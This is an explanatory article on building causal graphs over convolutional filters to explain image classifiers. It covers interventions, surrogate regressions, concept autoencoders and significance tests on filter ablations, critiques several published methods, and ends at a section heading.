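# Causal graphs over convolutional filters for explaining image classifiers

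## Convolutional filters and what it means to call one a cause

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes after training on labelled examples. It uses filters, small grids of numbers that slide across an image, each responding to some pattern such as an edge or a patch of brightness. Large networks have thousands of filters, and the patterns they respond to are learned in training rather than chosen by people. A causal graph over filters is a diagram that shows which filters affect the network's output for one class, with arrows for the connections that carry their effects. Researchers build such graphs to explain a classifier's outputs and sometimes to correct them. "Cause" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, and that meaning depends on how the network computes.

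### From an image to ten scores

LeNet is a small network for reading handwritten digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described the original. The sizes given here are from the simplified modern version in *LeNet*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

Suppose a network's input is a 28×28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten 3, and its first convolutional layer has six filters, each a 5×5 grid of weights. The network lays a filter over a 5×5 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the 25 products plus a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter over by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map (also called a channel), with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Two pixels of blank padding around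 the image keep the map at 28×28. Each filter uses the same 25 weights and bias at every position, so the layer needs only 156 parameters, and if the digit moves, the filter's response to it moves with it.

The activation function, in this version a sigmoid, then squashes every number in the map to a value between 0 and 1. A pooling layer averages each 2×2 block, which shrinks the six maps to 14×14. The loss of detail is deliberate. LeCun and colleagues explained that a 7 is recognisable from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down, and that the exact positions of these features vary from one 7 to the next.

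The second convolutional layer has 16 filters. Each reads all six pooled maps at once, so each consists of six 5×5 grids, 150 weights in all. If $m_i$ is the $i$-th pooled map and $w_{ij}$ the grid that second-layer filter $j$ applies to it, the filter's response at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$h_j(r,c) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_{u,v} w_{ij}(u,v)\, m_i(r+u,\,c+v)\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the bias and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. The 16 resulting maps measure 10×10, and pooling cuts them to 5×5. That leaves 400 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers before it: 120 units, then 84, then 10. The last ten numbers are the logits, one score per digit. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and the digit with the highest logit is the network's answer.

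Dive into Deep Learning trained LeNet on small pictures of clothing and inspected the first six filters. Some reproduced the filled silhouette of the garment. Others responded to its left or right edge because their weights had bright columns beside dark ones. Which filter took which role changed from one training run to the next, so a statement about "filter 4" applies only to one trained copy of LeNet, not to the design.

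The 1998 original differs in two ways that matter when drawing its graph. First, only the last of its second-layer filters read all six maps, and the first six filters read three each. A map cannot directly affect a filter that does not read it, so no experiment is needed to rule out that effect. Second, each output unit measured the distance to a hand-designed template of a character instead of producing a logit, so a low number meant a good match.

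### What a saliency map leaves out

The most common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which shades each pixel of the input image by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Some methods compute the shading from gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's score for that answer would change if the pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes.

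Two complaints about saliency maps motivate the work on filter graphs, and *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) makes both. The first is that a saliency map does not show how the units inside the network interact to reach a prediction. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) had already made much the same point, arguing that a map of relevant pixels does not help anyone reason about how removing a given filter would change the predictions. It also argued that saliency maps establish only a correlation and cannot show what would happen if part of the image were masked. That may be fair to the activation-based maps it cites, but not to methods that cover part of the image and run the network again, because covering a patch is also an experiment on the network, performed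 on pixels rather than filters. The complaint that saliency maps do not show how units interact inside the network still applies to those methods. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) draws a similar distinction, separating methods that score input features from methods that identify the responsible components.

The other complaint is that the maps can be noisy, with relevance scattered over pixels that have no evident connection to the object. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a white wolf that ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, labelled "Malamute". The existing methods either failed on it or gave scattered shading, while their own method picked out the head and body. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is one hard image chosen by the proponents of a rival method. Ahmad and colleagues also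 acknowledge that the noise may come from either the method that draws the map or the network itself. If a network relies on scattered pixels, an accurate map should look scattered.

### The causal vocabulary

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each one, which computes it from certain other variables, its parents. Narendra and colleagues write the equation as

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, N_i),$$

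where $PA_i$ are the parents of $X_i$ and $N_i$ is random noise. The sign := marks an assignment, which runs one way only: changing a parent changes the child, and changing the child leaves the parent alone. An arrow from every parent to its child gives the graph. In LeNet, the response of second-layer filter 7 is a variable, the six pooled maps are its parents, and the equation for $h_j$ above is its $f$. The noise term drops out, because the same image produces the same response every time.

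McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of language models, that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input is set from outside the graph and determines every activation and output. They add that the same treatment applies to any deterministic feedforward network, which covers image classifiers.

An intervention, written $do(Z=z)$ using the do-operator, replaces the equation for one variable $Z$ with a chosen value $z$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, we can intervene on filter 7 by setting its map to zero for any image and then running the later layers as usual. In the graph, this removes the arrows into filter 7 but keeps the arrows out of it.

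Causal analysis is needed here because setting a filter's response is different from observing it. Suppose that filter 7 responds weakly on many images that also get a low logit for 3. Most of those images may be 1s and 7s, in which case the image explains both facts and filter 7 may contribute nothing. Setting the filter's response to zero on an image of a 3 rules out that explanation, because the image stays the same. Cirillo and colleagues list the filter's average response over a dataset as a common alternative to zero. An intervention can also change a connection instead of a filter. In the supplement to their paper, Ahmad and colleagues define an intervention that multiplies a connection's weight by a factor $\beta$. A factor of 0 removes the connection, and a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it.

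The treatment effect is the resulting change in the logit of the class under study, and the average treatment effect is its mean over a set of images:

$$ATE = E[y \mid do(z_1)] - E[y \mid do(z_0)],$$

with $z_1$ standing for "remove the connection" and $z_0$ for "do nothing". For instance, if silencing a filter changes the logit for 3 by −1.5, −0.3 and −2.7 on three images of a 3, the average effect is −1.5. Medical trials need averages because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. A network has no such difficulty. The same image can go through the intact and the altered copy, so the effect on each single image is open to view, and the average serves only to summarise a class.

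A filter is critical for a class if removing it significantly lowers the class's logit, and harmful if removing it significantly raises the logit. Ahmad and colleagues call harmful filters "noisy". If removing a filter makes no significant difference, it is neutral for that class, though it may be critical for another.

Mediation occurs when one variable affects another through variables in between. A first-layer edge filter in LeNet can raise the logit for 3 only through the second-layer filters that take its feature map as input, so those filters mediate its effect. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's total effect, where a change spreads along every available path, from its direct effect, where the change travels only along the direct path to the output. In LeNet, only the 84 units of the last hidden layer have such a path. A convolutional filter therefore has no direct effect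 on a logit, and an experimenter who changes one measures the combined result of everything downstream.

Necessity and sufficiency are different properties of a filter or group of filters. A group is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. For example, filter 7 is necessary for recognising 3s if LeNet stops recognising them when the filter is silenced. In practice, papers use a weaker criterion. *CausAdv* (2024), a method for detecting manipulated images, counts a filter as causal if removing it alone lowers the predicted probability. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit necessary if cutting its connections significantly lowers the logit. But a logit can fall from 9 to 8 and still be the highest of the ten, so "necessary" in this literature often means only that the filter contributes.

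The two measures can also move in opposite directions, because a probability depends on all ten logits. Removing a filter may lower the logit for 3 but raise the probability of 3 if the other logits fall further.

A group of filters is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces that behaviour with the rest switched off or held fixed. For example, eight of LeNet's second-layer filters are sufficient for recognising 3s if the network still recognises them with the other eight silenced. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes this property in its definition of a circuit, a part of the network's computational graph that can recreate the input-output behaviour on its own. The whole network is trivially sufficient for whatever it does, so sufficiency is informative only when the group is small. Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. Two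 filters that carry the same information may each be sufficient, in which case neither is necessary, and a filter needed to recognise every 3 may not be sufficient on its own. Removing filters one at a time therefore tests for necessity in the weak sense, but not for sufficiency.

### Causes in the network and causes in the world

A classifier trained on photographs that nearly always show wolves in snow may have a filter that responds to snow. If silencing that filter lowers the "wolf" logit on picture after picture, the filter is a cause of the answer "wolf" in the sense just defined. This is a fact about the network and not about what makes an animal a wolf, since a dog photographed in snow is still a dog whatever the classifier answers.

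McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal model of its own computation. They explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

It is an easy point to lose when an author presents causal analysis as a remedy for spurious correlations, as Ahmad and colleagues do when they fault older methods for being susceptible to those that the model picked up in training. Interventions do guard against one kind of error, that of crediting a filter which merely happens to be active when the right answer comes out. They do not remove a bad habit from the network. If the classifier leans on snow, the snow filter is critical, and a correct causal graph has to include it. (That makes the graph useful to someone looking for bad habits, provided they can tell that the filter responds to snow, which the intervention by itself does not reveal.)

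A causal claim about a filter also depends on which images its effect was averaged over. Cirillo and colleagues warn that a component responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. In the imagined case, the snow filter would look critical on the training photographs but neutral on photographs of wolves in a summer forest.

### A graph that is already known

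The causal graph of a neural network is known from the start, whereas researchers in epidemiology or economics usually have to infer theirs from observations and, at best, a few experiments. Narendra and colleagues take the graph directly from the network's architecture, with an arrow from every filter in one layer to every filter in the next. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. An experimenter can also measure and change every variable in a network exactly, which is not possible with weather, brains or economies.

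But the complete graph explains nothing to a human reader. LeNet is tiny by current standards, but its 226 filters and hidden units and ten outputs have 12,936 links among them, which contain most of the network's 61,706 parameters. The graph is also the same for every digit, so it cannot show what is particular to recognising a 3. Even with every equation known, finding out which filters matter for a class requires running the network with parts of it altered. The 22 convolutional filters alone allow about 4.2 million combinations of on and off.

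So the task is to select and summarise. The graph that Ahmad and colleagues give for the digit 3 keeps three of the six filters in LeNet's first layer and eight of the sixteen in its second. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* similarly defines an interpretation as a causal graph that explains the network's computation graph but is much smaller. Even when the whole network is open to inspection, such a summary can be wrong, because it can leave out filters that matter or credit filters that do not. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories cut off from the model's internal workings. Their remedy is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. Roughly, an intervention on the simple model must give the same result as the corresponding intervention on the network. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay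 on the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability", relies on the same theory. It excludes from the term's narrow technical sense any work that only correlates internal features with inputs and outputs.

The two main families of methods simplify the known graph in different ways. Narendra and colleagues record filter responses and fit simpler equations between them, so their summary is an estimated model with its own errors. Ahmad and colleagues keep the network's equations, cut a filter's outgoing connections and test whether the logit changes.

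## Causal models estimated from recorded filter responses

In 2018 Narendra and colleagues built surrogates, simple models that stand in for complicated ones, for three image classifiers. Each surrogate consists of fitted equations that predict the responses in one layer from those in the layer before. One can use these equations to estimate how much accuracy the network would lose if a given filter were removed, without changing the network itself. The estimate's reliability depends on how closely the surrogate matches the network, and the published figures leave a lot of doubt about that.

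### Reducing a feature map to one number

The network's wiring supplied the graph, but each filter still needed an equation. Causal graphs often use a table listing a variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, but this is unworkable for a large network. In VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, each filter at the start of the fourth block reads 256 maps. Even if every map had only two states, the table for one filter would need $2^{256}$ rows, or about $10^{77}$. Narendra and colleagues therefore used regression, which fits a formula to recorded examples.

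Regression needs numbers, and a filter's response is a grid. The more successful of their two ways to turn the grid into a number was the Frobenius norm: square every value in the map, add up the squares and take the square root. For a 2×2 map,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|M\|=\sqrt{1+4+4+16}=5.$$

The norm measures how strongly the filter responded overall, but not where or in what pattern. A 2×2 map with a 5 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 5, and so does one with 2.5 in every cell. A filter for horizontal strokes could give the same norm for the bar at the top of a 7 and the bar at the foot of a 2.

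The next layer depends on information that the norm discards, such as where in a map the response occurs. Suppose that two maps each have a single bright cell, with values 3 and 4, and a filter in the next layer adds the maps together. If the bright cells are in the same place, the sum has one cell with the value 7, and its norm is 7. If they are in different places, the sum contains a 3 and a 4, and its norm is 5. The parents' norms are 3 and 4 in both cases, so an equation that uses only those norms cannot be right in both. More expressive equations than linear ones might improve the surrogate, as Narendra and colleagues suggest, but not in a case like this.

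The other reduction was a binary code:

$$\phi(M_j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|M_j\|<\mu_j+\sigma_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the filter's average norm over the dataset and $\sigma_j$ measures the spread. The motivation was an earlier observation that filters with low variance carry more information, and Narendra and colleagues describe the code as marking whether a filter has high variance. But the formula compares the response to one image with the filter's usual range, so a 0 means that this image set off the filter unusually strongly. The code also cannot represent the removal of a filter. A silenced filter has a norm of zero, which is below the threshold, so it gets a 1, the same code as a filter that is responding normally.

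### One equation per filter

For the norms, the equations were linear:

$$r_j = a_j + \sum_i b_{ij}\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the norm of the $i$-th map in the previous layer, $r_j$ is the norm to predict, and regression supplies $a_j$ and the weights $b_{ij}$.

Ordinary recordings are a poor basis for those weights, because the same image drives all the filters in a layer and a regression can attribute one filter's effect to another. Narendra and colleagues therefore added interventional data by setting a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero, running the rest of the network, and recording the norms downstream. Each filter is then sometimes zero for reasons unrelated to the image, which helps the regression separate its effect from those of the other filters in the layer. The model takes its arrows from the network's architecture and estimates their strengths from both observational and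 interventional data.

The errors of the fitted equations are hard to interpret because squared error depends on the scale of the responses, which is partly arbitrary. With plain linear regression, the mean squared error averaged 0.361 for VGG19, 3.44 for ResNet32 (a 32-layer network with shortcut connections that skip layers) and 22.2 for LeNet5. The worst single equations had errors of 12.9, 307 and 376, respectively. These differences don't establish that VGG19 was the easiest to imitate. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the fact that in networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, multiplying a unit's response by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged. The same change would multiply the squared error of that unit's equation by 100.

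The same fact undermines variance as a measure of importance, which Narendra and colleagues considered a good one. Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100 and applied a pruning method that discards the units with the lowest variance. The sets of units it kept in functionally identical networks had an overlap of 0.35 (shared units as a fraction of all units in either set), while random choice would give about a third. The two lines of work also conflict on whether low-variance units matter, since this pruning method discards them and the earlier observation was that they are informative.

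### Surrogate accuracy against network accuracy

Narendra and colleagues trained all three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. To check each surrogate, they ran the dataset through the fitted equations, much as one would run it through the network, and counted the correct answers.

| Network | Network accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Smallest possible disagreement |
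|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.91 | 0.902 | 0.8% of images |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7% |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4% |

The last column is the difference between the two accuracies, assuming both were measured on the same images. If one model is right 12.4 percentage points more often than another, they must give different answers on at least 12.4% of those images.

The paper calls these accuracies "reasonable and satisfactory". For ResNet32 that is generous. LeNet5 is the more instructive failure, because its surrogate did better than the network. A surrogate should reproduce the network's answers, including the wrong ones. On at least 12.4% of the photographs, LeNet5 was wrong and the surrogate was right, so the surrogate was doing something there that LeNet5 does not do. Its ranking of filters may then describe a better classifier than the one under study. (There may be a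 duller explanation. The paper does not say whether the equations were fitted and tested on the same images, or whether both accuracies come from the same set.)

VGG19 and its surrogate had similar accuracy, but this doesn't establish that they behave similarly. The network was wrong on 9% of the photographs and the surrogate on 9.8%, and the published results don't show whether these were the same photographs. If the two models were never wrong on the same photograph, they would disagree on 18.8% of them.

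It is also puzzling that the surrogates scored so well. A chain of linear equations is equivalent to a single linear equation, so the procedure, taken literally, gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the norms in the network's first layer. VGG19 has 64 filters in that layer, and a standard LeNet has six. It is hard to believe that weighted sums of six numbers, with no information about where anything is in the picture, could classify 83% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Perhaps each layer's equations received the network's actual responses from the previous layer instead of the surrogate's own predictions. The test would then have measured little more than the last layer of equations, and errors could not have built up. The paper's comparison with forward propagation suggests otherwise but doesn't settle the matter.

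With the binary code, the surrogate scored below the 10% expected from random guessing on ten equal classes. Yet its individual equations seemed accurate. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, predicted the codes in VGG19 with an average accuracy of 98.7%. Part of that accuracy comes from 1s being more common than 0s. If a filter's norms follow a bell curve and $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation, about 84% of images get a 1, so an equation that always predicts 1 is right 84% of the time. (Support vector machines, another method in the comparison, averaged 84.8%.) The remaining errors also add up. At 98.7% accuracy, a layer of 512 filters has about seven wrong codes for each image, and the next layer's equations take those codes as input. The worst equation was right only 72% of the time.

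Narendra and colleagues blame the information lost when a whole map is reduced to one bit. That probably explains most of the result, although lost information alone should leave a model at chance, not below it. A score well below chance would point to errors in a consistent direction, but they give no figure, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

All of these checks used intact networks. The surrogate is meant to predict the effect of removing a filter, but Narendra and colleagues never compared its predictions with losses measured in the network after a removal. Later work on causal abstraction makes that kind of comparison central. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter records a filter's response to one image, then runs the network on a second image with the filter held at that response. The experimenter makes the matching change in the simplified model and compares the outputs.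 One strict definition in *Parasite Features* (2026) requires equal outputs for every pair of images. Asiaee uses a graded version, the share of such swaps after which both models name the same class, and cites earlier evidence that ordinary accuracy can miss failures of mechanism. Agreement under swaps can also be a training target. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a loss that penalises the second model whenever its output probabilities under a swap differ from the network's. The only similar element in training the 2018 surrogates was the 10% random zeroing, which the final check did not use.

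### What the surrogate saves

The practical argument for the surrogate was that it needs only one round of fitting and no retraining. Narendra and colleagues describe the standard way to measure a component's importance as removing it, then retraining and retesting the network. That takes a lot of computation for one filter and is impractical for thousands.

But ablating a filter directly does not require retraining either, since one can set its response to zero in the trained network and run the test images again. The surrogate's interventional data was produced by the same operation. VGG19 has 5,504 convolutional filters, so testing each one takes 5,504 passes over the test set. That is a fair amount of computing, but building the surrogate also requires recording every filter's responses, repeating this with random filters off, and fitting thousands of regressions. Direct ablation on CIFAR-10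 is now routine. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that silencing eight selected filters per class cut accuracy from 100% to 61.7% on images that the network had classified correctly, while silencing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Retraining also changes what ablation measures, because the remaining filters can take over the work of the one removed. The result then shows whether a network could manage without the filter, rather than how much the trained network relied on it. Asiaee pruned units from the last block of a small image transformer, which is not a convolutional network, and then trained the rest further. Every pruning method, including random removal, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy. Accuracy after retraining therefore gave almost no information about which units the original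 network had used. The surrogate's equations stay fixed when a filter is set to zero, so its predictions correspond to ablation without retraining, which also requires less compute.

A surrogate could still be useful for studying combinations of filters. VGG19 has about 15 million pairs of filters, and a set of small equations can evaluate them much faster than the network can. This speed is useful only if the predicted losses are accurate, and the comparison that would test their accuracy is missing.

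Narendra and colleagues drew modest results from the surrogate. They used only the norm version, because the binary code had failed as a stand-in for the network. Setting a norm to zero is the same as silencing the filter, since a map's norm is zero only if every value in it is zero. (Setting a norm to 5 would have no exact counterpart in the network, because many different maps have that norm.) For nine layers of VGG19, they list the three filters whose removal should reduce accuracy the most and the three whose removal should reduce it the least. In the first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 should matter most, and filters 8, 55 and 10 least. They do not report how large the losses are, so a reader can't tell whether the top and bottom of the list differ by ten points or a tenth of a point. The ranking is also for accuracy over all ten classes, so it does not show which filters matter for recognising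 a particular class, such as frogs.

They also proposed using the surrogate to predict the effects of compressing a network, moving it to a new task or changing its training settings, but they tested none of these uses. Predicting the effects of new training settings looks doubtful, since a new training run produces new filters and the old equations would not apply to them.

### Concepts in place of filters

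Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) had objected to this choice of variables a few months earlier in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They argued that a causal model over individual neurons is technically correct but explains nothing to a person who wants to know whether the network detected a pedestrian's head. They also doubted that individual activations have any special status. Adding two linear layers to a network, the second undoing the first, leaves the output unchanged, but the activations between them can be almost any mixture of the original ones.

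Their variables, which they called concepts, were compressed summaries of a layer's activations. They computed these with autoencoders, small networks that compress their input into a code and then reconstruct the input from it. They placed three or four autoencoders at intervals among the convolutional layers, training the shallowest first and leaving it in place while they trained the next. The training loss had three parts. A shallow loss compared the reconstructed activations with the originals. A deep loss, weighted far more heavily, compared the network's output probabilities with and without the autoencoder, so the code could omit detail that mattered little to the classifier's output. An interpretability loss favoured codes that were sparse, spatially smooth and independent of each other. They adjusted the weights of the three losses by hand, in factors of ten, until the output looked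 reasonable, so the resulting concepts depend partly on their taste.

Unlike a Frobenius norm, each concept is still a small image, so it keeps the location that the norm throws away. (What such an image depicts is a separate problem, which also arises for filters.)

The edges rest on intervention. Harradon and colleagues changed variables experimentally to learn a Bayesian network, a graph with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, which leads from the input through the concepts to the output. The effect of setting concept $x_i$ to a value $x_i'$ is

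$$P(x_j \mid do(x_i'), Z_{X_i}) - P(x_j \mid Z_{X_i}),$$

where $x_j$ is the outcome of interest, such as the label "pedestrian", and $Z_{X_i}$ is whatever is known about the image and the network, apart from anything downstream of the concept. They then averaged this effect over the values the concept might take, weighting each by its probability given all the evidence, including the network's answer. The result shows how far the concept's likely values raised the probability of that answer.

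Harradon and colleagues had a further reason for not intervening on raw activations. Because the activations in a layer are correlated in complicated ways, changing some of them can produce a combination that no image would produce, and the network's response to it may be misleading. This is a fair objection to zeroing a random 10% of filters, and to ablation in general. They expected the autoencoder to avoid the problem by capturing the correlations in its code. It may do so in part, but changing one concept while the others stay fixed can also create a combination that no image would produce. Their formal condition for a good concept model doesn't cover this case, because it only requires the concept model and the neuron model to agree after changes to the input, not after changes to the concepts.

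### Interventions on the image alone

An experimenter can avoid impossible activations by leaving the inside of the network alone. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, took this route with a method called TRACER. It replaces selected parts of the input with a neutral baseline value, runs the network on the original and the altered copies, and records the activations of every layer. (The altered picture may itself be unlike any photograph, so the problem moves to the input and does not disappear altogether.)

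TRACER's nodes are groups of layers, so its graph is much coarser than a graph of filters. It groups layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1. Roughly, two layers score high if inputs that produce similar responses in one also produce similar responses in the other. Neighbouring layers with a score above a threshold become one node. An arrow connects two nodes if they contain adjacent layers, or if some layer in one is similar enough to some layer in the other.

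TRACER's interventions are genuine, but the arrows in its graph do not record their effects. The first rule always links neighbouring groups, regardless of the data, because it restates the order of the layers. The second rule is based on similarity, and two layers can be similar without either acting directly on the other. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier without shortcut connections, a layer can affect distant layers only through the ones in between. When Diallo and colleagues applied TRACER to an AlexNet that read a handwritten digit, they got four nodes in a single chain, which was the only answer that could have been correct for that architecture. TRACER does measure the effects of intervention when it calculates the importance of parts of the image, which depends on how much masking them changes the output of each group.

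Diallo and colleagues offered compression as the main evidence that the graph is useful. For about 85% of the digits they analysed, a chain with two intermediate nodes was enough. They used that chain to design a network with 0.06 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 11.7 million, and it reached 99.48% accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 99.64%. However, they trained the small network from scratch on the same data, so it is a new classifier, and its accuracy cannot confirm how AlexNet worked. They also did not compare it with an equally small network designed without TRACER. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and the result may only show that AlexNet was far too large for the task.

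### Arrows between pairs of feature maps

Causality maps again describe individual filters, and they involve no intervention. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), a thesis on medical imaging, starts from the idea that removing a car from a photograph also removes its wheels, whereas removing a wheel leaves the car. This asymmetry suggests that the car's presence causes the wheel's. The thesis looks for similar asymmetries between the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer.

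The method scales the maps so that all values lie between 0 and 1 and treats each value as the probability that the filter's feature is present at that spot. For each pair of maps $F^i$ and $F^j$ it then estimates a conditional probability. One version is

$$P(F^i \mid F^j)=\frac{\max F^i\cdot \max F^j}{\sum F^j},$$

where the maximum and the sum run over all cells of a map. If $P(F^i\mid F^j)$ is greater than $P(F^j\mid F^i)$, the method draws an arrow from $i$ to $j$ and counts feature $i$ as a cause of feature $j$.

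Suppose one 2×2 map has the values 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and another has 0.5 in every cell. The product of the maxima is 0.45, and the sums are 1 and 2. The probability of the first feature given the second is 0.45/2 = 0.225, and that of the second given the first is 0.45/1 = 0.45, so the arrow runs from the second map to the first. Swapping $i$ and $j$ does not change the product in the numerator, so the arrow always runs from the map with the larger sum to the map with the smaller one. It carries no information about whether the two features tend to appear together.

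The other version replaces the maxima and sums with a Lehmer mean, a type of average with an adjustable parameter, and applies it to every product of a cell in one map with a cell in the other. The Lehmer mean of all these products equals the Lehmer mean of the first map times that of the second. Dividing by the second map's mean leaves only the first map's mean, so the "probability of $F^i$ given $F^j$" does not depend on $F^j$. By this algebra, each arrow compares two totals or two averages that could have been computed separately, so the asymmetries are not even the weak causality signals based on co-occurrence that Carloni calls them.

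Carloni used the arrows to improve classifiers, in a module called Mulcat. For each map, Mulcat subtracts the number of times it is an effect from the number of times it is a cause, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies the map by the result. The classifier then receives both the reweighted and the original maps. Because the arrows only rank the maps by size, the map ranked $r$-th out of $k$ gets the weight $k+1-2r$, or zero if that is negative. With 512 maps, the top one gets a weight of 511 and the lower half get weights of zero.

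The module raised ResNet18's accuracy on slides of breast tissue from 88.5% to between 90.7% and 91.6%, averaged over four training runs. On prostate scans, accuracy rose from 68.4% to between 70.0% and 71.8%. These gains may be overstated, because each variant of the module was the best of seven ways to compute the map, while the plain network was not selected from several options.

A second setting reverses the subtraction and favours effects over causes. Both settings beat the plain network on both datasets, and neither was consistently more accurate, although one would expect the direction to matter if the arrows captured causal structure. Carloni acknowledges that the variants performed about equally, and prefers the "causes" setting because its heat maps concentrated more on the gland in the prostate scans. As a control, he replaced the weights with random numbers, and accuracy fell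 below the plain network's on both datasets. He takes this as a sign that the module computes something significant. But the random weights changed at every training step, so any stable ranking of the maps might have passed the same test. He also concedes that comparing features two at a time cannot rule out a third feature that drives both.

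## Cutting a filter's connections and testing the effect

Ahmad and colleagues experiment on the network itself instead of a surrogate. To learn what a filter contributes to a class, they reduce the weights on its outgoing connections, which they call a path intervention, and measure how the class's logit changes over many images. They then use a significance test to label the filter critical, neutral or harmful. The measurement is simple and exact, but the labels are less reliable because they depend on how many images and filters are tested and on whether zero accurately represents the absence of a signal.

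### The treatment effect of a cut

In LeNet, a 5×5 grid of weights connects each first-layer filter to each of the 16 second-layer filters, so 400 weights lead out of a single filter. To intervene on filter $j$, Ahmad and colleagues multiply a chosen set of these weights, $w_j$, by a factor $\beta$ and hold every other weight in the network fixed. They choose the weights that lead to next-layer filters they have already found critical for the class. By default they set $\beta$ to 0, which removes the connections. For an image $x$ and a class $k$, the treatment effect is

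$$TE_j(x)=\hat y_k(x;\,\beta w_j)-\hat y_k(x;\,w_j),$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The intact logit comes second, so a negative effect means that the logit fell when the connections went. A filter that helps the class therefore has a negative effect, which is easy to read the wrong way round.

Suppose that filters A, B and C all feed one filter in the next layer, which uses a ReLU. At a single position on one image of a 3, A contributes 1.7 to the next filter's sum, B contributes 0.1, C contributes −0.6, and the bias is 0.3. The sum is 1.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Suppose also that the logit for 3 is twice this response plus 4 from the rest of the network, for a total of 7. Cutting A's connection leaves a sum of −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the logit falls to 4 and the effect is −3.0. Cutting B's connection leaves a sum of 1.4 and a logit of 6.8, an effect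 of −0.2. Cutting C's connection raises the sum to 2.1 and the logit to 8.2, an effect of +1.2.

The change in the logit is not proportional to how much a connection is weakened. With $\beta=0.5$, A still contributes 0.85, so the sum is 0.65 and the logit is 5.3. The effect is −1.7, more than half the −3.0 effect of full removal, because full removal makes the sum negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

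### Sorting filters with a significance test

A single image may be untypical, so the experimenter repeats the cuts on more images of the same class. Here are invented results for five images of a 3, starting with the one above:

| Connection cut | Effects on the logit for 3 | Mean | $t$ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0, −2.2, −3.6, −1.8, −2.4 | −2.60 | −8.2 | critical |
| B | −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4, 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.2 | neutral |
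| C | 1.2, 0.5, 1.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.00 | 5.3 | harmful |

The column headed $t$ compares the mean effect with the scatter from image to image:

$$t=\frac{\overline{TE}_j}{s_j/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the effects and $n$ the number of images. If the true average effect were zero, five images would give a $t$ beyond ±2.78 less than 5% of the time. A and C pass that limit, on opposite sides of zero, and B does not.

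In the 2023 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues used a z-test, which sets the limit at ±1.96 regardless of the number of images. They argued that with enough images the chance variation follows a bell curve. The published version uses a two-sided t-test instead, with the same threshold of 0.05. The change matters for very small samples, but with 100 images it only moves the limit from 1.96 to 1.98.

Both versions state the criterion as $P\{TE=0\}<0.05$. The notation suggests the probability that the effect is zero, but both tests give a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average effect were zero. A p-value can be small even for a filter whose true average effect is zero.

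It is also not quite clear what varies in the test. In the supplement, Ahmad and colleagues describe the mean and variance as taken "over all possible changes in one subgraph". This could mean that they compare each filter with the others in its layer, rather than testing whether its effects across many images differ from zero. Their graph for the digit 3 makes that reading unlikely because it keeps half of the second layer's filters, but at most about a quarter of any set of numbers can lie 1.96 or more standard deviations from the set's mean.

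### What the labels mean

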